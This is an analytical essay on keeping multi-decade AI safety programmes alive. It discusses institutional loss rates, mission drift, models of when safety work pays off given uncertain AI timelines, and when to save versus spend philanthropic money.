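# Multi-decade AI safety programmes and how commitment to them is kept or lost

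## What a multi-decade safety programme is, and what it means to sustain one

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. It includes technical research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, as well as the laws, treaties and public bodies that limit how companies and states build them. Some of this work produces results within months, such as a test that catches a dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model. Other work takes far longer, often longer than a grant, a government or a job usually lasts.

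A long-horizon programme is a set of safety activities whose main benefit its founders expect ten or more years after it starts. Founding a research field is the clearest example. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was then trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Training people can take similarly long to pay off, since a doctorate takes a few years but the student's influence may come only when she runs a laboratory or advises a minister. Building an institution is also slow. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. Writing a book doesn't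 meet the definition, because Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to have a real effect.

Keeping a treaty in force is a less obvious case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades. Whereas a research field keeps most of what it has learned after a bad year, a treaty like this protects people only while it is in force, and a lapse in its twentieth year could allow the development it had prevented for nineteen years.

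Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that early effort spent on recruiting, training or raising money can multiply the effort available later, and that some research has to go through stages that can't be run in parallel. He also argued that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, so detailed research done decades ahead may address the wrong problem. His advice was to build general capacity first and leave most of the specialised work for later. This makes sense because people can direct general capacity to whatever matters most when the time comes, but they can just as easily use it for something else.

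### Whether decades remain

People who work on AI disagree about whether such programmes are worth starting, in large part because they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress or by being able to take over if its goals conflicted with ours. A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to its possible arrival dates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI of roughly this kind would almost certainly come by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. If Amodei is right, a twenty-year programme begun today would finish long after the event it was meant to prepare for. The gap is partly because the two men are forecasting different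 events, but better definitions may not close it. A commenter on the forum version of Ord's essay, *Broad timelines*, objected that people will argue for years over whether AI "could take over from humanity" yet. Ord thinks the evidence cannot settle the date and that planners should take the whole range of dates seriously.

How long the world has before transformative AI is a separate question from whether a safety programme could last that long. Someone who is sure we have forty more years may still doubt that any institute would keep to its purpose for all of them. It is also possible to think a foundation could easily survive a century but see no point in endowing one, because transformative AI will arrive in 2029. The two questions are connected for the proposed treaty, because a ban that worked would delay transformative AI and would then have to last through the delay.

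### Money, people and purpose

Commitment to a programme here means continuing to provide money and staff with the skill and authority to do the work, and continuing to use both for the founders' original purpose. Any one of these can be lost while the others remain.

A foundation can lose its money even if its trustees remain loyal. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), Michael Dickens looked at investment records for 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018 and found nationwide expropriation in two of them, Russia and China, both after communist revolutions. A foundation that kept its whole endowment in either country would have lost it.

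The Long-Term Future Fund, which began making grants for AI safety and related causes in 2017, looks more like a programme that lost its people. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of its managers explains why he and his colleagues are moving on. He also describes other funders wondering how to deploy billions of dollars from employees of AI companies, so a general shortage of philanthropic money was not a reason for the closure. A successor fund has opened with a new team and a different scope. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it cannot rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one. That seems right, since much of what it evaluated was the judgement of people who have now left.

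An institution can survive and keep its money after losing its original purpose. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (2020), Trammell, an economist who studies whether donors should invest now in order to give later, gave Wiblin, Lempel and Harris the example of medieval religious orders, which often began with serious vows of poverty and had palaces two hundred years later. Reformers then broke away to return to the original simplicity, but they did not take with them the wealth that donors had given the first monks.

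A programme can also change its legal form and lose nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991 with a 15-year limit. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts, the Soviet Union ceased to exist before the term ran out, and Washington and Moscow went on to sign two more agreements on strategic arms. Counting treaties would suggest that the programme had ended, even though the two sides were still limiting their arsenals by agreement.

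### The annual loss rate

The annual loss rate is the chance in a given year that a programme closes, loses its resources or abandons its purpose. If the rate stays at *r*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 2% a year, for instance, a programme has a 98% chance of lasting one year and 98% of 98% (about 96%) of lasting two.

| Annual loss rate | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 50 years |
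|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 8% |

A programme with a 2% chance of ending each year has a slightly better than even chance of lasting thirty years. At 5% a year, that chance falls to about one in five, though hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two rates over a single grant cycle.

The arithmetic in this table is much more certain than where real programmes fall in it. The 0.5% figure comes from Trammell, who called it "very tentative" and said he based it on a cursory look at foundations and other institutions, most of them from the past few hundred years, that had set out to last and had fairly well-defined values. He left out family trusts, which had done badly. Dickens uses the same figure for institutions, adding only that nations seem to disappear at about that rate too, and says he knows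 of no detailed investigation of institutional failure. Companies disappear much faster. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009 and found that half of any group had disappeared after about a decade. That is roughly 7% a year, or a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years, though a firm that disappears in a merger may leave its business running under another name.

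The formula requires the rate to be constant. Daepp and colleagues found that it was nearly constant for the firms they studied, whose chance of dying did not depend on their age. The same may not hold for a charitable fund. Trammell accepted that a fund might become more likely to lose its money as it grew, because a large fund attracts people who want to seize it, but he added that it can also spend more on defending itself.

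It also treats each year as an independent draw, and many programmes do not run like that. Suppose a treaty has no risk of collapse for fourteen years, then a 26% chance of collapse when its term expires in the fifteenth. Over two such terms, it has the same 55% chance of surviving as a programme with a 2% chance of collapse every year. But an observer who checked on the treaty in year twelve would have seen no risk and learned nothing about the risk in year fifteen.

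The chance that at least one programme survives also depends on whether they would fail together. If ten institutes each have a 5% annual risk of closing, and those risks are independent, the chance that at least one is still open after thirty years is about 91%. If all ten depend on the same donor and would close together, it is 21%, the same as for a single institute. Dickens makes a similar point about altruistic wealth, most of which belongs to a few very large givers.

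Nobody knows a programme's annual failure rate, and using the average of the possible rates understates its chance of lasting. For example, a programme might be equally likely to be sturdy, with a 0.5% chance of failing each year, or fragile, with a 5% chance. The average rate of 2.75% implies a 43% chance of lasting thirty years. The true chance is about 54%, the average of 86% for a sturdy programme and 21% for a fragile one. At sixty years the gap is wider, with a true chance of 39% and an implied chance of 19%. This is because fragile programmes mostly fail early, so the survivors are increasingly the sturdy ones.

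Ord (2023) works this out in general in *The Lindy Effect*, named for the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. If the rate of ending is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum *K*, the chance of surviving to time *t* is (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/*Kt*, which over long periods falls in proportion to 1/*t* instead of exponentially. This slow decline requires that the rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. If every programme has some minimum risk above zero, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially again.

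As a programme ages, observers can become more confident that it is sturdy even if the programme itself has not grown stronger. In the example above, a programme that has reached its thirtieth year is four times as likely to be sturdy as fragile, yet nothing about it has changed since it opened. Some institutions do improve by surviving trouble, but a long life alone does not show that they have.

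### Drift and learning

It is easy to date a programme's closure but harder to say when a programme has abandoned its purpose, so a count of losses depends on what counts as abandonment. Drift is a change of purpose that the founders would reject even if they knew what their successors know. Learning is a change of plan that serves the original purpose better in light of new evidence. Ordinary usage blurs the two. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drifting effectively* (2019) notes that people invariably use "mission drift" as a reproach, and reports research finding that such change can benefit an organisation if its leaders manage it skilfully.

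*A model of value drift*, a summary of a master's thesis in economics, formally separates beliefs from preferences. Each generation of decision-makers has a belief about the state of the world and a preference about what to do, and must either take one irreversible decision or leave it to the next generation. Waiting improves beliefs because information accumulates, but preferences drift in the meantime. The founders therefore both gain and lose by handing the decision on, and whether they should depends on whether beliefs improve faster than preferences drift.

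In the model the two quantities are separate variables, but in practice an outsider sees only what the organisation does. Trammell's example is ScotsCare, a charity that began some four centuries ago to help poor Scots in London. Suppose its trustees now decided to help poor Londoners of every origin. The change would be learning if the founders cared about destitution and Scots were simply the destitute people they saw around them, but drift if they cared about their fellow Scots. The trustees' action and the charity's accounts would be identical in both cases, and nobody can ask the founders. Keeping strictly to the charity's terms would not solve the problem, because if the founders cared about destitution, that would be a failure to learn.

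Fidelity can also go wrong simply because the original purpose was mistaken. If the founder made that purpose very hard to change, its errors are hard to correct too. The Rhodes Scholarships at first excluded women, and Wiblin recalled in the same interview that it took an act of Parliament to open them to a broader group.

This makes the loss rate hard to measure, because two careful people could study the same hundred institutions and reach different figures if they disagree about what the founders wanted. Trammell gave this as a reason why he had no proper statistics on drift. The rate also misses gradual drift, in which purposes shift a little every year and there may be no year in which anyone could say that the programme was lost. Commenting on the thesis, Trammell said that he had been treating drift as an *x*% annual chance of heirs running off with the money, which adds *x* to the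 rate at which a donor should discount later giving. If values instead move slightly but surely each year, he wrote, it might be best to spend much more quickly.

### What the evidence can bear

That exchange shows how formal models can reveal which assumption drives a conclusion, in this case the shape of drift as much as its speed. However, they cannot establish a real institute's loss rate. An organisation's planning documents record what its leaders intended and whether they thought about succession or a funder's departure, but they are limited as evidence because leaders write them before the pressure arrives.

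Survival statistics come closest to giving an actual rate, but the rate depends on which institutions are chosen for comparison. The chance of lasting thirty years is 86% for Trammell's foundations and about 12% for Daepp's companies, and an AI safety institute is not obviously like either. The statistics also record closures much better than changes of purpose. Dickens points out that over long periods it is often unclear whether outside forces ended an institution or its leaders lost focus. Histories of older treaties and agencies can sometimes settle that for a single case by showing who stopped paying or who changed the mandate, and why. But they don't show how common such cases are, and institutions that survived tend to leave better records than those that did not.

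AI safety's own record is the closest match in subject but also the shortest. Ord's paper discusses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that gives a sense of how little such a short record shows. If we initially treat every annual chance of failure from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and an institute then survives ten years, the rule puts its chance of failing in the next year at one in twelve. The same reasoning gives it a 27% chance of lasting another thirty years. The starting assumption is too pessimistic for most institutions, because it treats a 90% annual failure rate as being as likely as a 1% one, but a more optimistic estimate has to rest on something besides the ten-year record.

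## Models of when safety work pays off

A programme certain to survive for thirty years could still be a bad investment, because transformative AI might arrive in year ten or the early work might address the wrong problem. Since 2014 a few researchers have tried to model how the value of safety work depends on when people do it. The models are simple and their inputs are mostly guesses, but they show which guesses affect the results most.

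### Five effects of timing

Ord's 2014 essay describes five effects, one of which, nearsightedness, favours waiting. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could have avoided this by starting later. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done decades ahead is worth less than a tenth of the same research done nearer the time.

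The other four effects favour starting early. Course setting means finding out that a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction, which is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree or better management. Ord also counts anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement, and such changes help more when made early. A reform that cuts the annual loss rate from 5% to 2% raises the chance of lasting twenty years from 36% to 67% if made at the start, but only to 42% if made in year fifteen.

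Growth means using labour to produce more labour later. Ord suggests that an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours eventually. At 15% compound growth a year, that return would take about 33 years, and a movement with a 5% chance of failing each year has only an 18% chance of lasting that long. Ord does not make this calculation, but he warns that rapid growth can change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse.

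He is least sure about serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. Serial depth is a reason not to save all the researchers for the final year, but the examples he knows from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

Ord also thinks labour spent on growth or course setting now could plausibly produce ten times as much value. Both this figure and his "less than a tenth" for early research are rough judgements that he does not derive. He allows exceptions for early research that helps to show whether a risk is real, wins academic respect for the subject, or gives a movement something concrete to gather around. When the Global Priorities Project, a research group, shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader added that it can be good to use a movement's effort while it is available,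 because the movement might disband or its members might lose interest.

Ord based the essay's timetable on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. He recommended more growth and course setting over the following decade, and a greater focus on specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so even someone whose forecast has not changed since 2014 should already have begun shifting towards specific research.

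### Why an early deadline can matter more

Another reader objected that if AI might arrive in either ten years or fifty, and most safety work would happen after year twenty, then someone working now would do a larger share of the total if AI came in ten years than if it came in fifty. Someone replied that early workers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for their successors, so the effects should cancel out. That is right for any single arrival date, because the order of the work doesn't matter if it is all finished in time, but it doesn't account for the difference in the total amount of work between arrival dates.

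Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled this difference. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a few powers of ten. If it is as likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000, then going from 10 to 100 adds the same chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes 90 researcher-years instead of 9,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total work, so an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work people will have done before they need the answer.

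He compared AI that comes soon (*S*, within 20 years) with AI that comes later (*L*, between 20 and 70 years away). The relative value *v* of a little extra work on each is

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* measures how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total relevant work that people will eventually do on the problem. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to about 3.3, so extra work on early AI came out about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

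This result comes from the factor of 10. One person's effort today adds little if AI comes late, because many more people will have time to join the field, in a richer world. If AI comes soon, almost nobody else will be able to help. Without diminishing returns, this factor would drop out and the answer would be 0.33, meaning that work on late AI would be three times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt says that his models' results depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption.

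The formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption. Work on each problem now grows exponentially, driven by the work people have already done. Someone who raises today's total by 1% leaves it 1% higher ever after, and with logarithmic returns an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is near or far. The value of extra work then depends on the probability of each case and on *h*, the work people have already done on it:

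*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

The median estimates were 0.22 and 3, which multiply to 0.66 and imply that work on late AI is about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt calls the assumption of unbroken exponential growth probably unrealistic. The model also omits any annual loss rate, which matters because a field that loses its funders in year twelve does not stay 1% ahead.

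The individual estimates varied so much that the first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to each question and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that both kinds of work deserved attention and that the models gave weak support to doing more for the early case.

### What forecasters expect now

All of this depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers forecasts from five groups of experts. Every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

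In his Forethought essay of March 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. This is close to the 2040 he quoted from the survey in 2014, although that date was for a different event. The forecast date was 26 years away in 2014 and is 12 years away now.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, expects major changes sooner. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

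The simplest method used by Kokotajlo's group starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work at twice their unaided speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to twenty times normal speed. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Methods based on company revenue and on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete give similar dates. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, though the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. His colleague Brendan Halstead's forecast is more cautious than the model's, with a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

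An automated coder could appear well before AI transforms the world. The group's forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments impose. Someone planning a treaty to slow AI cannot use them to work out how long the treaty would have to last.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on the panel expects AGI by 2050. The experts were forecasting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. Ord describes the community forecast for AGI on the public forecasting site Metaculus as very broad. The site's average forecast went from about fifty years away to about five within five years, according to a graph Ord reproduces. A twenty-year programme would have to keep its supporters through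 revisions of that size.

These dates change the answer from Cotton-Barratt's models. Under Ord's median, more than half the probability falls in the next twenty years, so *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) rises from 0.22 to more than 1. If the other 2015 estimates still held, work on early AI would be more than 15 times as valuable as work on late AI in the first model and more than 3 times as valuable in the second. But they probably don't all hold. In 2015 the median respondent thought people had done three times as much work on the late case as on the early one, and much of the field has since turned towards early AI. If that has reversed the ratio of late to early work, work on late AI could again be more valuable in the second model.

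### The case for slow projects

Ord accepts that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI, but he thinks people already working on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He points out that even forecasters known for short timelines consider a wide range of dates plausible. In March 2026, Kokotajlo gave AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

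Ord's own example is writing another book, which would take five years and which he once thought he had no time for. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would have expected if he had ignored AI's arrival. A writer whose book would do 30% more good than her next-best project should still write it.

The example favours slow projects more than most would, because it assumes that a book published a month before transformative AI has as much effect as one published ten years before. A book also stays in libraries after its author and publisher lose interest, while an institute needs funding for its staff every year. Ord recognises another disadvantage, that direct work on safety may be worth more now because so few people are doing it, and says this can matter more than the risk of being late.

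Overall, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. This is plausible if, as he says, people's best options are often several times better than their second best. On his forecast, a ten-year project has a little over a 50% chance of finishing before transformative AI. Ignoring the risk that the project itself fails, it would have to be almost twice as good to match one that pays off immediately.

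### Leverage at different dates

The calculation so far treats effort as equally useful whenever AI arrives. Leverage is the good that a given effort would do if transformative AI arrived at a particular date. A modest difference in leverage can change a plan. A response to Ord on the blog Multiplier gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year from then until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033, she could work for seven years without the degree or for five years at 1.4 times the effect, and the total would be the same.

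The post then replaces the single date with the share of important decisions that fall in each period, since some will come before transformative AI and some after. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed rough figures of 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. By studying, the student gives up the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036, or 18 points, so the degree is worthwhile. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because few people are working on the problem now and it is easier to tell which companies and politicians will matter. With that change, she gives up 45 points to gain 18, and the degree is no longer worthwhile.

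Any multiplier above 1.2 would have reversed the conclusion. The author took the 3 from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says the figure may be totally wrong.

MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether short timelines have more leverage at all in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They consider three dates for AI that fully automates AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They point out that the value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. People who favour short timelines usually discuss only the reduction. MacAskill and Taylor tried to estimate the second factor by multiplying the chances of clearing four further hurdles. This gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a future close to the best possible.

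| Chance, if there is no AI takeover | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
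| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which narrows the gap a little.)

The estimate for each hurdle assumes that the world has cleared the ones above it. MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks it unlikely that people with good enough values will hold power. But both give their highest total to 2035. They expect a very early arrival to bring faster change and a greater danger of coups, and a very late one to give China and other authoritarian governments more control.

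The bottom row covers only one part of leverage. To do as much good in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case, someone would need to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 times as much on Taylor's figures, or about 1.5 times as much on MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced people who can start direct work immediately may manage that. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they recommend that funders concentrate on dates closer to 2035. For work to improve the future if there is no takeover, they tentatively favour 2045.

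Forethought labels this a rough research note, and its authors call several of their inputs "illegible guesses". They initially expected later dates to look best, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first, so the ranking deserves little weight. Their more useful point is that an estimate of leverage has to include how good the future would be, even if nobody can yet estimate that reliably.

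They also point out that later dates allow resources to grow, and estimate that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year. They accept that it could die out, drift from its values or lose its resources, but say that the growth rate can be adjusted for these risks. The adjusted rate gives the right average but can mislead about the likely outcome. At 10% a year, resources grow 5.6-fold over the eighteen years from 2027 to 2045. If there is also a 5% chance each year of losing everything, the average falls to 2.2-fold, and the chance that nothing is left by 2045 is about 60%.

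One commenter on the forum version of Ord's essay agrees that timelines are broad but still recommends that most people focus on short ones. The commenter expects work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks that in practice work aimed at late AI is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. This seems right for many projects. A research group that forms to prepare for 2028 can move to new problems in 2032, as Forethought's note also observes, while outreach to high-school students does little by 2028. But another commenter doubts that short-timeline work is so harmless if AI comes late, because companies have used the belief that AI is near to justify advancing it themselves. Forethought adds that some work for later dates loses value if people postpone it.

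### Two risks at once

A slow project can fail because transformative AI arrives first or because the programme behind it does not last. Suppose a funder is choosing between a project that pays off immediately and one that takes eight years. She thinks there is a 65% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, which is consistent with Ord's forecast of a 20% chance within five years and 50% within twelve. The slow project also depends on a programme that has a 5% chance of ending each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that the project pays off is 0.65 × 0.95⁸, or about 43%. To match the fast project in expected value, it would have to be worth about 2.3 times as much if it succeeded. If she considered only when AI will arrive, as Ord does with his book, the figure would be about 1.5.

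The table shows how many times as valuable the slow project would have to be under other assumptions.

| Chance of no transformative AI within eight years | 0.5% annual loss rate | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 65% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The bottom row is close to what Kokotajlo's figures imply. Over eight years, the result varies more across the range of views about AI than across the range of loss rates, but the funder can influence the loss rate.

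The example assumes that the fast project is just as useful if AI comes late. If it were useless in that case, it would be useful only 35% of the time, and the slow project would need to be only 0.8 times as valuable to match it. If instead the fast project is useful at either date but three times as valuable when AI comes early, the figure rises to 3.9. Which project is better can therefore depend on how useful short-timeline work remains if AI comes late.

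The two risks may also be linked. If slow programmes tend to close when AI is about to arrive, perhaps because donors move their money to urgent work, many of the closures make no difference, since those programmes would have been too late anyway. The chance of success could then be as high as 65%. If programmes tend to close when AI is late, it could fall to 31%, and the slow project would have to be worth about 3.2 times as much as the fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both give reasons to worry about the second possibility. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if safety work conveyed too much confidence in early AI, it could look silly when AI did not arrive on schedule, making it harder to win attention for the case where AI arrives later. Ord fears that by 2035 people may regard ideas about AI risk as discredited because the predicted changes have not happened. Programmes built for a late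 arrival would then lose support while they still had work to do.

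## Saving money for later safety work

A donor who fears that safety work will lose its supporters before AI arrives could invest money now for whoever is still doing the work later. This is a form of patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money to give more, or to better purposes, later. Nobody has to keep an institute staffed in the meantime, but the money has to last, and the people who control it must still share the donor's aims.

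### The argument for waiting

*What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (Founders Pledge, 2024) summarises the case for investing money now to give later, which the charity first made in its 2020 report *Investing to Give*. US shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, so invested money doubles roughly every ten years. The post opens with the prospect of multiplying a gift by 750,000, which would take two centuries at 7% a year.

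A donor who waits can also use research that others have funded in the meantime, and has money ready for a sudden emergency. For AI safety, these benefits could matter even more than the investment returns. Thirty years at a 7% annual return multiplies the money by 7.6, but if Ord is right about how little early research is worth, waiting could make the same research more than ten times as valuable.

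Trammell's argument depends on how other donors behave. Most people would rather have a benefit now than the same benefit later simply because it is sooner, a tendency economists call pure time preference. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live will therefore think others give too early, and can partly correct this by saving their own money.

Waiting risks expropriation, drift and missing good opportunities in the meantime. Wiblin and colleagues add that a late gift could be useless because humanity has destroyed itself, or because everyone has become so rich that philanthropy can do little. Transformative AI could cause either outcome.

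*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* raises a different objection. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people today, the recipients can invest it themselves, and at 7% a year they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it, the donor needs a reason to overrule them by saving the money instead. Trammell's reason is that people are more impatient than is good for them and their descendants. The objection is weaker for AI safety, since many of the people safety work is meant to protect are not yet alive and cannot invest the money themselves.

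These considerations combine into a simple rule. Waiting one more year is better than giving now if

(1 + *r*)(1 − *l*)(1 − *a*)*q* > 1

where *r* is the real return, *l* is the annual loss rate, *a* is the chance that transformative AI arrives during the year and makes the money useless, and *q* is the good a dollar does next year divided by the good it does this year. Learning raises *q*, and a missed opportunity lowers it. With a 7% return, a 2% loss rate and *q* equal to 1, waiting wins only if *a* is below about 4.6%. At a 5% loss rate the limit is 1.6%.

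Ord's median date is twelve years away, which would correspond to a constant *a* of 5.6%, so the donor should give now at either loss rate. The margin is small at the lower rate, where waiting would again be better if a dollar became just over 1% more useful each year.

### Thirty years of waiting

A constant annual chance doesn't fit a forecast as broad as Ord's, so this example uses a single long wait instead. At a 7% real return, $2 million grows to about $15.2 million in thirty years. A 2% annual chance of losing everything reduces the expected sum to $8.3 million, and a 5% chance reduces it to $3.3 million. The table, in millions of dollars, adds the possibility that transformative AI arrives first and makes the money useless.

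| Chance of no transformative AI within 30 years | No annual loss | 2% annual loss rate | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.2 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 30% row is roughly what Ord's forecast implies. At a 2% loss rate, the donor who waits can expect $2.5 million on average, which is a little better than giving $2 million now. That average combines a 16% chance of having $15.2 million to spend with an 84% chance of having nothing useful. Going by the average is reasonable for a small donor in a large field, but not for a donor who controls most of a field's money. If she saves it all, the field will have almost nothing in the 70% of cases where AI arrives within thirty years.

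The 7% return may also be too high, since it comes from a country whose markets did unusually well. *A rational altruist punch in the stomach* is an online discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's argument for investing over thousands of years. In it, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that about 2% was a better guess for the twentieth century once investors count the markets that failed. At 2%, a 2% loss rate cancels the growth, and the donor can expect slightly less than her original $2 million after thirty years even if AI never arrives.

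### Other people's money

A donor who controls only part of a cause's budget also has to consider how the other donors will respond. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) treats this as a separate problem, because a patient donor's spending schedule affects when the others spend.

Suppose a field's main funder has $90 million and wants the field to spend $60 million this decade and $40 million in the next. Another donor has $10 million and wants more left for the second decade. If he spends his money now, she spends $50 million now and keeps $40 million. If he saves it, she spends $60 million now and keeps $30 million. Ignoring investment returns, the field spends the same amount in each decade either way. His saving has an effect only once she has no more money to move into this decade. If they had $50 million each and he saved all of his, she would spend all of hers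 this decade, and the field would have $50 million left for the next rather than the $40 million she wanted.

In many of Trammell's formal models, too, the patient donor invests everything for a long time while the impatient donor pays for the work, and takes over once the impatient donor has finished spending. For two donors with equal funds and a narrow cause, he guesses that the patient donor should start spending after about fifty years.

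If AI is likely to arrive within twelve years, a donor who saves for fifty will probably miss the chance to spend before it does. The argument also assumes that other donors are impatient, but many spend quickly on AI safety because they expect AI soon. A donor who shares their forecast has no impatience of theirs to offset by saving. One who expects AI later than they do has a reason to save, but only because he disagrees with their forecast, and he would lose that reason if they turned out to be right.

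### A model for AI safety funders

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, avoided this game by assuming a single funder. They built their model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. The funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at about $4 billion. Each year she decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, which includes anything from personal connections with AI developers to passing laws. With their best guesses filled in, the three stocks change over time as follows:

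d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

*M* is money, *R* is research, *I* is influence, and *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on research and influence. The growth rate *r* starts at 20% a year, roughly the recent growth of the effective altruism movement's wealth, and falls towards 8.5%. Because of the exponent 0.3, doubling research spending produces only 23% more new research. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, but influence halves in under three years. One reason is that a company where safety advocates have friends can lose ground to its rivals. The influence that a dollar buys, *c*, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, as more people compete for AI developers' attention.

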